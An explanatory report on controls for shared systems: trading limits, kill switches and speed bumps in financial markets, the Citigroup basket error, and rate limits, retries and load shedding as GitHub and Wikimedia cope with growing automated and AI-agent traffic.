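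A position limit works only if it counts orders that have not yet traded. Suppose a firm may hold at most 10,000 contracts. It holds 6,000, has open orders to buy another 3,000, and tries to buy 2,000 more. The system should refuse, because the firm would hold 11,000 if all the orders traded. A check that counted only current holdings, as Knight's did, would accept the order.

The FIA recommends that staff independent of trading manage position limits where possible, and that systems refuse every order in a product until someone sets a maximum size for it. That default is sensible because a forgotten setting then causes a delay instead of an unlimited order.

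The EU requires limits like these under MiFID II, its main law on securities markets. The law's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6 (the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages they send and the number of times a strategy repeats.

### The broker's checks

A trading firm that is not a member of an exchange usually sends its orders through a broker that is a member. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires the broker to block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, that look wrong in price or size, or that seem to duplicate earlier ones. The rule also covers a broker's trading for itself, with a limit based on the broker's capital.

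The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to keep these checks under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may use software from an exchange or another outside company, but not from the customer or from a company whose business ties with the customer could interfere. The broker must also investigate whether the software works rather than take the supplier's word for it.

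Customers who are about to reach a limit in the middle of a trade that looks promising have the strongest reason to raise it, and they may be the least able to see that the trade is a mistake. The EU's RTS 6 gives brokers sole power over the limits on clients with direct access to an exchange. Brokers could be a model for AI companies, which are in a somewhat similar position between a deployer and a shared system.

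Separate limits can add up to more than the broker intended. If a customer has $10 million of credit and the broker enters that figure in separate controls at three exchanges, the customer can send $30 million of orders, so the broker has to coordinate the three. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists failures to consider controls in aggregate, such as missing excessive messages spread over several connections. FINRA also found inadequate procedures for ensuring that temporary limit increases expire.

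### Message throttles and order-to-trade ratios

An exchange can apply the same minimum checks to everyone, whichever broker they use. The FIA recommends that exchanges cap the size of orders in each product as a second line of defence. An exchange can also use a message throttle, which warns a participant or rejects its messages when it sends too many per second, such as new orders, changes and cancellations. Too many messages from one trader can slow the exchange's systems and leave other traders working from old information.

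According to the FIA, a message throttle should never reject a cancellation. If a faulty program sends 500 orders in a second and the exchange then refuses all further messages, the exchange protects its computers, but the firm cannot cancel the orders. On any shared system, a throttle that treats all requests alike can also block requests to stop or undo something.

Exchanges also use order-to-trade ratios, which compare the orders a participant submits with the quantity it trades. A trader who submits 50,000 orders and trades 1,000 contracts has a ratio of 50 to 1. The exchange publishes a threshold for each product and may set a higher one for market makers, who have to keep updating their offers in many products at once. A high ratio can reveal a firm that floods the order book without trading much. Knight's faulty router would probably have stayed under the threshold, because so many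 of its orders traded. The FIA notes that exchanges calculate the ratio after the session ends, so it can discourage excessive orders but cannot interrupt a runaway program.

The FIA urges caution about making message throttles compulsory, because it would be hard to find one rule that fits every strategy and product. RTS 6 partly avoids this problem by requiring each firm to have a message limit without setting the same number for all of them. But a firm can comply with a limit that is too high to be useful.

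### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a participant from sending new orders and usually cancels those still waiting in the order book. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their open orders on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm might have to shut down all its trading to stop one faulty algorithm.

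ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may meet the requirement by combining switches and procedures across several systems, provided that a single decision can withdraw all its orders at once.

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after 45 minutes, it would still have had its unwanted positions. Stopping can also create new risk. If a market maker has sold in one market and is about to buy in another to offset the sale, a switch that blocks the purchase leaves it exposed to a price rise. Some kill switches therefore still allow orders that reduce risk.

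A kill switch saves time only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act. RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. At its average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades and lost about $850,000 every five seconds, so losses could reach that level before anyone had read the alert. The FIA treats the kill switch as a last resort, for when other actions have failed or may not be feasible. It also recommends that exchanges and brokers tell their counterparties clearly when they may use one. A trader should not be able to reverse a broker's decision to cut it off.

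A firm needs a kill switch for errors that its other controls were not designed to catch. Knight had controls at several points before orders reached its router, but the fault arose in the router itself. The FIA therefore seems too confident in suggesting that a kill switch may be redundant if everyone has adequate pre-trade limits.

### Drop copies

A firm can catch some errors only by comparing its own records with someone else's. An exchange can send the firm a "drop copy", a separate report of the firm's trades and order changes, as close to real time as possible. The firm's software compares this report with its trading system's records. If the trading system shows purchases of 1,000 shares and the drop copy shows 50,000, something is wrong, even if every order was small and reasonably priced.

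The copy of the trade records has to come from outside the system being checked, because a program that miscounts its trades cannot provide a reliable count. At Knight, one part of the software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. A comparison that automatically stopped the router when the records disagreed could have ended the episode early. RTS 6 requires firms to make such comparisons in real time where exchanges and brokers supply the data in real time.

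A drop copy records trades that have already happened, so it cannot prevent the first loss. It helps people notice a problem sooner, but it loses most of that value if the result is an email that nobody reads.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading arm had many of these controls on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of $444 billion.

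The trader checked the size using one figure. A data feed was down, so the software had replaced the missing index price with −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was what the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The count comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms. Of the warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss. The trader dismissed them all together, without scrolling through the list, and then clicked "OK" in a second window that gave the remaining value as about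 $196 billion.

The FCA's figures trace what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | – | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
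| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to individual orders, and the one on value started at $2 billion. The mistaken basket contained hundreds of orders, many below that threshold, and those that passed averaged about $670 million. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the whole mistaken basket. It was also nearly 70 times the intended trade, so it would hardly have interfered with ordinary business.

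The soft blocks did have a $100 million limit on the basket's total value, but because of the missing data, they produced a warning that the system could not find the value. A separate control suspended selling in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

Two monitoring teams also failed to stop the sale. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

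The algorithm's slow pace limited the damage. It was spreading the sale over the whole day and had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the order was cancelled. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added the $4 billion basket limit in London, lowered the limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

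In 2024, EU regulators followed up on the crash by reviewing firms' pre-trade limits, and found that most firms had them but that their quality varied. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, says that a block does not count as hard if the trader or trading desk can override it. It adds that traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. ESMA recommends that soft blocks take some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the order. At Citigroup, retyping would have given the trader a second chance to enter 58 million in the right field.

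Hard blocks sometimes stop an order that the firm wants to send. RTS 6 allows a temporary exception for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk department verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. This takes longer than clicking "OK" on a warning, but it ensures that a second person checks the order.

### Many firms within their limits

All these limits apply to one firm or one customer at a time. Suppose 100 firms may each sell up to $50 million of shares, which each can easily afford, and the same news prompts them all to sell at once. Together they can send $5 billion of orders that pass every check into a market where buyers want only $500 million.

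During the Flash Crash of 2010, the fast traders were behaving as usual, and their holdings stayed so small that position limits would have done little to restrain them.

A broker bases a customer's credit limit mainly on the customer's ability to pay, so an order can be within the limit and still be too large for the market to absorb. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits for the effect of their orders as prices and liquidity change. But a firm cannot see what orders others are about to send, and a customer can split a sale among several brokers so that each sees only part of it.

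Stricter limits for each firm could make a collective failure worse. The market makers whose systems stopped in May 2010 were each being prudent, but together they left the market without enough buyers.

An exchange can see the combined orders in its own market and halt trading when prices fall too far. In principle, it could also lower every firm's allowance as the order book thins, to keep total selling in proportion to the number of buyers. The FIA opposes changing message limits in this way because firms need to know in advance what the exchange expects of them. A shrinking allowance might also repeat the magnet effect, as firms hurried to sell while they still could.

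## Speed bumps and batch auctions on exchanges

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange deliberately adds to incoming orders. It deals with trading in which a firm makes money by being a few microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than others. This trading works as its owners intended, unlike the malfunctions that halts, order limits and kill switches deal with. A speed bump does not stop a crash. The best-known one, which lasts 350 microseconds, would have slightly delayed each sale in the Flash Crash of 2010 without preventing any.

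### The race for an outdated price

Market makers post offers for the same share on many exchanges. When the price moves on one exchange, their offers on the others are out of date until they send new ones. A trader with faster connections can buy at the old price before the offer changes, then sell at the new price with very little risk. Traders call this latency arbitrage. In *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a US federal appeals court ruling, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) notes that information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey.

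IEX, which became a registered stock exchange in 2016, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which adds 350 microseconds. Suppose two sellers on IEX are offering a share at $10.00 when buyers on another exchange push its price up to $10.05. One seller has an ordinary order, which only the seller can change. The other has a pegged order, which IEX itself keeps in line with the market price. The times below are invented but realistic, in microseconds after the price moves:

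| Event | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fast trader's order to buy at $10.00 reaches IEX's matching system | 200 | 550 |
| IEX finishes repricing the pegged order | 260 | 260 |
| Slower seller's message changing the ordinary order reaches the matching system | 300 | 650 |

Without the delay, the fast trader arrives first and buys from both sellers at $10.00. With the delay, IEX moves the pegged order to $10.05 before the fast trader arrives. The ordinary order still sells for $10.00, because the coil delays that seller's message as long as the fast trader's.

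So a delay for everyone doesn't change who arrives first. The delay protects the pegged order only because IEX receives other exchanges' prices without it and, as the SEC explains in the Federal Register, updates pegged orders inside its own system. If those prices also passed through the coil, IEX would finish repricing at 610 microseconds and the fast trader would again arrive first.

At first IEX protected only pegged orders that other traders could not see. In 2020 the SEC approved a publicly displayed version called D-Limit, which IEX reprices when a formula predicts that the market price is about to move against it. To justify the change, IEX reported that 24% of the trading on its exchange took place while the formula was predicting such a move, though these periods made up only 0.007% of the day, or less than two seconds. Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-frequency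 trader, challenged the approval, but the D.C. Circuit (2022), the appeals court in Washington, upheld it, reasoning that only incredible luck or incredible technology could place so many trades in those moments.

### How often traders race

Most market data show only successful trades and cancellations, so researchers can see who won a race but not who lost. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used records that Britain's FCA had obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the same offer at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

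The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner was most often 5 to 10 microseconds ahead. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one, and won because of small random differences in how quickly the exchange's computers passed messages on. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races, often at the expense of slower firms.

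The average prize was about £2. Prizes in the UK totalled about £60 million a year, from which Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to roughly $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The worldwide figure is much less certain, since it depends on other markets resembling London in 2015. Either way, the cost to any one investor is small, at about 0.005% of the value traded, or £50 on a £1 million trade. A pension fund that trades billions would notice this cost, unlike someone saving for retirement.

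### Which delays US regulators allowed

IEX's application to become an exchange drew 474 comments, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors’ Exchange, LLC* (2016). A delay on one exchange concerned the others partly because US trading venues generally may not trade shares at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Orders might therefore have to go through IEX's coil even if their senders didn't want the delay. Under SEC staff guidance, summarised by the law firm Parker Poe (2016), a delay of less than one millisecond is too short to matter, and other venues must still respect the exchange's prices. IEX's delay is about a third of a millisecond.

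An asymmetric speed bump delays traders who want to accept an existing offer but not the market maker who posted it. The market maker can use the delay to cancel the offer without any help from the exchange. Speed bumps of the same length can have different designs. Markets Media's *Speed Bumps Questioned* describes a Chicago Stock Exchange proposal for a 350-microsecond delay, the same length as IEX's, but only for orders that could trade immediately.

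Cboe, a large exchange operator, proposed an asymmetric delay of up to four milliseconds for its EDGA exchange. Some firms receive Chicago's futures prices, which often move first, over microwave links faster than ordinary fibre, and one supporter argued that four milliseconds would cancel out that advantage. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020), the SEC said Cboe had assumed without evidence that the fast traders used microwave links and the market makers used fibre. It also said the plan would delay orders in every share, including those with no related contract in Chicago.

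The opponents included both fast traders and the kind of investors that Cboe said would benefit. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump* lists BlackRock, a large asset manager, and groups representing mutual funds.

An asymmetric delay can hurt an investor who has no speed advantage. Suppose a fund wants to buy 3,000 shares and sends orders for 1,000 to each of three exchanges. Two of the orders trade immediately, but the third exchange holds the order for four milliseconds. In that time, the market maker there sees the other two trades and cancels its offer, which traders call quote fading. The fund then has to buy the last 1,000 shares at a higher price, even though the offer was not outdated when it sent the order.

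Canada has tried such a delay. In 2015 the exchange TSX Alpha began holding up orders that would trade immediately by a random one to three milliseconds. The SEC relates the evidence that supporters and opponents of Cboe's plan drew from it:

- *The Value of a Millisecond*, a study by Haoming Chen and others, found that quote fading increased by 46% on average.
- Citadel Securities calculated that when large orders used up the shares on offer at a price, 70–80% of the volume offered on Alpha disappeared without trading, compared with 20–30% on other exchanges.
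- Trading firms told the Ontario Securities Commission that they were filling less of their orders on Alpha, especially orders they had sent to several exchanges at once.
- A study by Canada's industry regulator and its central bank found no evidence of harm to the market as a whole. One commenter pointed out that it did find higher trading costs for some investors, such as funds.

Cboe replied that average trade size on Alpha had increased, and that ordinary investors' orders still traded well if their brokers adapted to the delay. Citadel and Cboe both had a commercial interest in the outcome, but even Cboe conceded that brokers had to change how they sent orders. The lack of market-wide harm is only mildly reassuring, since Alpha is one of several Canadian exchanges and losses there could easily be too small to show up in a market-wide average.

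### IEX moves into options

IEX has since combined a delay for everyone with protection for market makers. In September 2025 the SEC approved IEX Options, an exchange for contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. Under the rules described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025), every order and quote, including those from market makers, waits 350 microseconds. But only market makers can have IEX automatically cancel or reprice their quotes when the price is about to move against them. The protection doesn't apply to moves in their favour, so IEX leaves the old quote in place.

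Citadel went to court again, calling this an unfair, one-sided privilege, but the appeals court ruled against it in May 2026. Rosenbaum explains that market makers supply more than 99% of the orders and quotes in options. They have to keep quoting throughout the day, and when one stock's price moves, they may need to update their quotes on hundreds or thousands of related options. IEX's formula is public, and IEX cannot change it without filing a new proposal with the SEC. IEX estimated that the repricing would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options it could reach 0.2%, or about 47 seconds.

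Citadel reasonably objected to those figures because ordinary investors may trade most when prices are moving, so the share of their orders affected could be much larger than the share of the day affected. Rosenbaum accepts that this is conceivable but notes that Citadel offered no evidence. IEX had no trading data either, because the exchange did not exist yet. Much of the evidence that latency arbitrage harms options trading came from letters by market makers, who stood to gain from the plan. One reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to faster traders. The judges had to decide only whether the SEC had acted reasonably, so their ruling doesn't establish that investors will get better prices.

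IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to the clearing house OCC (2026), and two months is too short to judge it. IEX's stock exchange has operated for ten years and handles just over 4% of US share trading. It has attracted enough customers to survive, but its delay does not prevent races on other exchanges.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

Making everyone equally fast would not end the races, because an exchange normally handles messages one at a time. Suppose four traders try to buy at an outdated price while the market maker tries to cancel the offer, and all five messages arrive together. If the exchange processes them in random order, the cancellation comes first only one time in five. The other four times, one of the traders profits from news that everyone had.

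Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders during each interval without executing them. At the end, it would execute trades at a single price at which buyers and sellers want to trade the same quantity. Arriving earlier within an interval would give an order no advantage.

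Being faster would then matter only if the interval happened to end after the fast trader had reacted and before the market maker had. If news comes at a random moment, the chance of that is

speed advantage ÷ length of interval

If a batch auction runs every tenth of a second, a trader who is 10 microseconds faster than a rival has a 1 in 10,000 chance of benefiting from that speed. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of New York Fed slides on the proposal, also mentions a shorter interval of 10 milliseconds, which raises the chance to 1 in 1,000. Few firms would pay for microwave towers to gain an advantage that so rarely matters.

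Even a market maker who fails to cancel in time loses much less in a batch auction. Suppose one is still offering 100 shares at $10.00 after their value has risen to $10.05. In continuous trading, the first buyer gets them for $10.00, and the market maker loses five cents a share. In an auction, two traders who have noticed the change must bid against each other. If one bids $10.04 and the other $10.05, the price will be between those bids, and the market maker will lose at most one cent a share.

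Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. They divided the prizes from races by the value of all other trading, which gave 0.0053%, and compared this with the average cost of trading immediately, just over 0.03%. The estimate is a prediction based on a market that still had races, and it assumes that competition would force market makers to pass on their savings. Budish, a co-author, also helped design the auctions that the estimate supports.

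Unlike speed bumps, batch auctions might improve stability slightly. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested that they would attract more orders at each price and so make very small flash crashes less likely. But a large crash, like that of 2010, lasts for thousands of auction intervals and would still require a trading halt. The auctions also face a practical obstacle in the US. Other exchanges could probably ignore the prices of an exchange that adopted them, because a tenth of a second between auctions is a hundred times the delay that SEC staff considered too short to matter.

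### Where a short delay would help

A delay of 350 microseconds can make a fast trader's investment in speed worthless, while someone who clicks "buy" on a phone cannot notice it. Few throttles hinder their target so much and other users so little, but this one works only when the reward goes to whoever arrives first. If a clinic released 50 appointments at 9 a.m. and filled them in order of arrival, AI agents would get there before people. They would be ahead by seconds or minutes, so a delay of microseconds would do nothing. The clinic could instead accept requests until 9:10 and draw lots, which is a batch auction without a price. It would need to allow only one entry per patient, or deployers would send more agents.

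Most of the load that agents put on shared systems does not come from racing each other. A fleet that uploads 1,000 commits an hour gains nothing by uploading before another fleet, and delaying each upload by 350 microseconds would add about a third of a second an hour in total. Longer delays can still be useful. Cooldowns for new software packages, for example, give people time to find malicious code, though, as at IEX, the delay helps only if someone uses that time to act.

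## Code hosting and APIs under agent traffic

In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale (GitHub 2026, *An update on GitHub availability*). Monthly commits then rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August.

If use doubles every four months, it grows tenfold in about 13 months and thirtyfold in about 20, so tripling the planned expansion added only a little over six months of room for growth. Pushes, which are uploads of one or more commits, have grown somewhat more slowly. According to Smith, monthly pushes rose from 690 million to 3.35 billion in a year. At that rate, a tenfold expansion would last about 17 months and a thirtyfold one about 26.

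GitHub's published commit counts don't all measure the same thing. Smith also reports 7.38 billion commits for September 2026, more than double the August figure, but the two numbers almost certainly come from different series. In its annual *Octoverse* report, GitHub (2025) counted nearly 100 million commits in August 2025, while Smith's figures imply more than a billion for the following month. The counts presumably include different projects, so only growth within a single series means much.

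### How much of the growth comes from agents

GitHub says the main driver is a rapid change in how people build software, and that work by agents accelerated sharply in the second half of December 2025. According to GitHub figures that EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September. The September number was 110 million, roughly six times the March number.

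Those figures imply that total pull requests rose from about 108 million a month to at most 275 million, and that pull requests drafted by agents made up at least 55% of the increase. Other pull requests also rose, from about 90 million a month to as many as 165 million. Some of these probably contain code that an agent wrote and a person submitted, so agents' true share may be higher.

Agents are therefore a large part of the growth in pull requests, but this doesn't show that they caused any particular outage. In his post on the outage of 17 August, Fedorov blames growth in commits and does not mention agents. GitHub said that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had probably caused an April failure of its search system. On 13 August, a routine job that deleted one organisation's data overwhelmed a shared database for half an hour.

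### The outage of 17 August 2026

Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026) reproduces GitHub's status reports, which give a fairly complete sequence. Times are in UTC.

1. At 13:28, traffic through a data centre in the central US reached a new peak. Services there rely on "sidecars", small helper programs that carry their network traffic. One sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's automatic scaling should have added capacity, but its policy monitored the main service and ignored the sidecar.
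2. Requests backed up, and four load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, ran out of network connections. Many services checked users' identities through them, so those checks slowed down or failed. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of downloads of archives and raw files.
3. Engineers moved some traffic to northern Virginia. Programs there were repeating failed requests too eagerly, which overloaded GitHub's internal load balancers, so engineers cut the number of retries.
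4. They then paused the load-balancing software on all four overloaded machines at once. Most services recovered by 16:36.
5. Copilot took longer. A bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could turn one failed request for a login credential into many. Requests to the service that issues those credentials rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers blocked them and let them back in gradually, and the service recovered at 21:02.

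The retry loop therefore helped keep Copilot partly unavailable for nearly four and a half hours after most of GitHub had recovered. The bug was in an editor that people use, so any agents involved did not cause it. GitHub has not published who sent the peak traffic, but it reported that several scraping attacks, in which programs copy content in bulk, hindered recovery.

Fedorov wrote that no code or configuration change caused this outage or another on 6 August, but GitHub's status report attributes the failure to scale to a "misconfigured policy". Both can be true if the policy had been misconfigured for some time and did no harm until traffic reached the sidecar's limit.

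The 6 August outage of GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests, lasted longer, at 10 hours and 42 minutes. According to GitHub's availability report for August 2026, a routine software update briefly took some servers out of use, and the rest were already so close to capacity that they failed.

The record since then is mixed. After only two incidents in September, GitHub counted eight in October. Its public status page, as Pingoru tallies it, lists many more, because GitHub includes minor problems there:

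| Month in 2026 | Incidents in GitHub's monthly reports | Incidents on its status page | Hours with an open incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 27 | 135 |
| May | 9 | 22 | 34 |
| June | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| July | 8 | 27 | 43 |
| August | 5 | 27 | 75 |
| September | 2 | 14 | 46 |
| October | 8 | 25 | 54 |

GitHub's monthly reports averaged four incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 and nearly seven from April to October 2026. Part of that rise may be a change in disclosure, because in April GitHub promised to publish small incidents as well as large ones. The counts also combine incidents with different causes. Two of August's five began at outside suppliers, one of which ran an AI model that Copilot offers. September had the fewest incidents of any month in the table, although traffic was still growing.

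### Token buckets

Many web services limit requests with a token bucket. The service keeps a counter for each customer, which holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses one token. When none are left, the service refuses the request, usually with a 429 response, the standard web reply "Too Many Requests". In a period of t seconds, a customer can make at most

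b + r·t

requests, which is a full bucket plus whatever arrives during the period. The capacity b sets how large a burst can be, and the refill rate r sets the long-run average.

Suppose b is 100 and r is 10 a second. A programmer clicking through pages will never notice this limit. Now suppose a deployer runs 20 agents on one API key, the credential the service uses to identify a customer, and each agent makes two requests a second. Together they use 40 tokens a second while 10 arrive, so the bucket loses 30 a second and empties in about 3.3 seconds. From then on, three quarters of their requests fail. In the first minute, 700 out of 2,400 succeed.

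Each agent alone would have used only a fifth of the allowance. If the agents can't see that they share a key, each may treat the refusals as a temporary fault and retry. The deployer could give each agent its own key, but the fleet could then make 200 requests a second, five times what it needs. The limit would no longer protect the service from this customer.

Requests also differ in how much work they cause. A service can deduct one token for reading a short file and 20 for a search across thousands of projects. This makes the limit harder to understand but matches it more closely to the actual work involved.

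GitHub's own products have run into limits like these. In November 2025, Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses, hit a rate limit on GitHub's store of container images. About 57% of its jobs missed their time target until GitHub slowed Dependabot down and raised the limit. In April 2026, rate limits delayed jobs for Copilot's cloud agent. The status notice *Disruption with some GitHub services* (2026) lists GitHub's remedies, including a separate limit for each type of API request and stored answers for common requests. On 19 May, a new feature increased calls to a component that several Copilot services shared. The services' combined requests exceeded its rate limit, and about 13% of Copilot's API requests failed at the peak, according to the notice *Incident with Copilot* (2026).

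A faulty rate limiter can also cause an outage by itself. On 15 September 2025, an update to one of GitHub's limiters made it refuse every request it handled, which disrupted most Copilot features for 25 minutes until GitHub reversed the change.

Even refusing a request takes some work, so it matters where a service applies the limit. By June 2026, GitHub had moved about 97% of its API rate limiting to the gateway, the point where requests enter. Before that, checking excess requests took up processes that were also needed to serve legitimate ones.

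### How retries multiply

Programs commonly repeat a request that fails. This is sensible when failures are brief and unrelated. Let p be the probability that an attempt fails and n the most attempts a program will make. The first attempt always happens, the second happens only if the first fails, and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

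With p = 0.01 and n = 4, the result is about 1.01, so retries add about 1% to the load. With p = 0.9, it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4, so the service receives about 3.4 times its usual traffic when nine in ten attempts are failing.

The formula treats p as fixed, but retries can raise it. Without retries, a server that can complete 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,100 new ones refuses 100 a second, or 9%. If programs repeat each refused request up to three times, total traffic settles at about 2,200 a second and about 55% of attempts fail. The traffic has doubled, but the server still completes only 1,000 requests a second. In practice it would complete fewer, because refusing requests also takes time.

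Retries multiply further when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose an editor calls a gateway, the gateway calls a login service and the login service calls a database, and each caller tries up to four times. If the database is down, a single click can cause

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

calls to it. At a 90% failure rate the average is about 10, because most chains succeed before using every attempt. An agent that restarts the whole task up to four times adds another layer and raises the maximum to 256. It may also try a different command to get the same result, which a program that counts identical requests would not recognise as a retry.

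Retries had caused trouble at GitHub a year earlier. On 12 August 2025, connections between its load balancers and search servers began failing intermittently. Retries hid the fault at first, then built up in queues until they made the problem worse. Up to 75% of searches failed, according to GitHub.

### Keeping retries under control

The simplest remedy is to wait before retrying. With exponential backoff, a program waits one second after the first failure, two after the second, four after the third and so on. But programs that fail at the same moment and follow the same schedule will all retry together each time, a problem known as a thundering herd, so engineers add a random delay, often called jitter. Backoff handles a short fault well, but during a long overload it mostly postpones the retries while new requests keep arriving.

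A retry budget limits a program's retries across all its requests, for example to one retry for every ten new requests. If the program makes 1,000 new requests a second and all of them fail, the budget allows 100 retries, for a total of 1,100. Without a budget, four attempts for each request would bring the total to 4,000. Budgets also limit how much retries multiply across layers. With a 10% budget at each of three layers, traffic rises to at most 1.1³, or about 1.33 times the original, compared with 64 times for four attempts at each layer.

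After the August outages, Fedorov announced that GitHub was applying consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to calls between its own services. Varying the timeouts should keep programs from giving up and retrying at the same moment. GitHub also planned to fix the VS Code bug, which was easier because Microsoft owns both GitHub and VS Code. GitHub can't impose a retry budget on an agent that another company built, so it can only refuse the requests and hope that the agent's software waits before trying again.

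In software, a "circuit breaker" stops one program from calling another that keeps failing. After a set number or share of failures, the caller stops trying for a while, say 30 seconds. It then sends a trial request and resumes normal calls if that succeeds. GitHub lacked an automatic safeguard of this general kind on 26 August, when a burst of events overloaded a database that GitHub Actions depends on, so engineers had to slow incoming work by hand. They set their first limits slightly too high to protect the database fully, and later had to loosen them gradually. The incident lasted almost three hours. GitHub now plans a breaker that slows incoming jobs as soon as the database shows signs of stress. Stock exchanges likewise set their thresholds before the next crash, because people choose numbers badly during one.

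Load shedding means an overloaded server refuses some requests so it can finish the others. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a second and 1,500 arrive. If it accepts them all, each one waits longer, many senders give up, and the server wastes processing time on answers no one is waiting for. If it quickly refuses the 500 least important, the remaining 1,000 finish on time. The operator has to decide in advance which requests are least important, and a busy customer may disagree.

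GitHub has gone further with load shedding than with circuit breakers. In June it was testing, on 5% of its real traffic, a system that drops low-priority database queries. In August its engineers used similar controls at the edge of its network during the outages. GitHub also reports that better overload protection for Git, the software underneath its code storage, let it serve 6.4% more traffic while the longest delay fell by 78%. It has not described what else changed over the same period, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Some improvement makes sense, though, because a server that drops requests that would fail anyway has more time for the rest.

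### Readers who do not sign in

Programs also strain shared systems just by reading them. On 8 June 2026, what GitHub called abusive, automated traffic from signed-out visitors hit its pages for pull requests, issues and software releases. For about two hours, 17% of signed-out requests to those pages failed, peaking at about 34%. Signed-in users noticed nothing, because GitHub serves the two groups from separate servers, but some automated jobs that fetched software releases without signing in failed. Unusual traffic disrupted signed-out visitors again on 12 and 13 August, and GitHub had seen a similar spike in December 2025, mostly in searches. It has not identified the senders, who may or may not have been AI companies.

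The evidence about AI is clearer at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, published by its engineers in April 2025, reports that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributes the growth largely to programs that collect material for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the requests that used the most computing resources. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores in data centres near them, while crawlers go through everything, including obscure pages that its main data centres have to supply.

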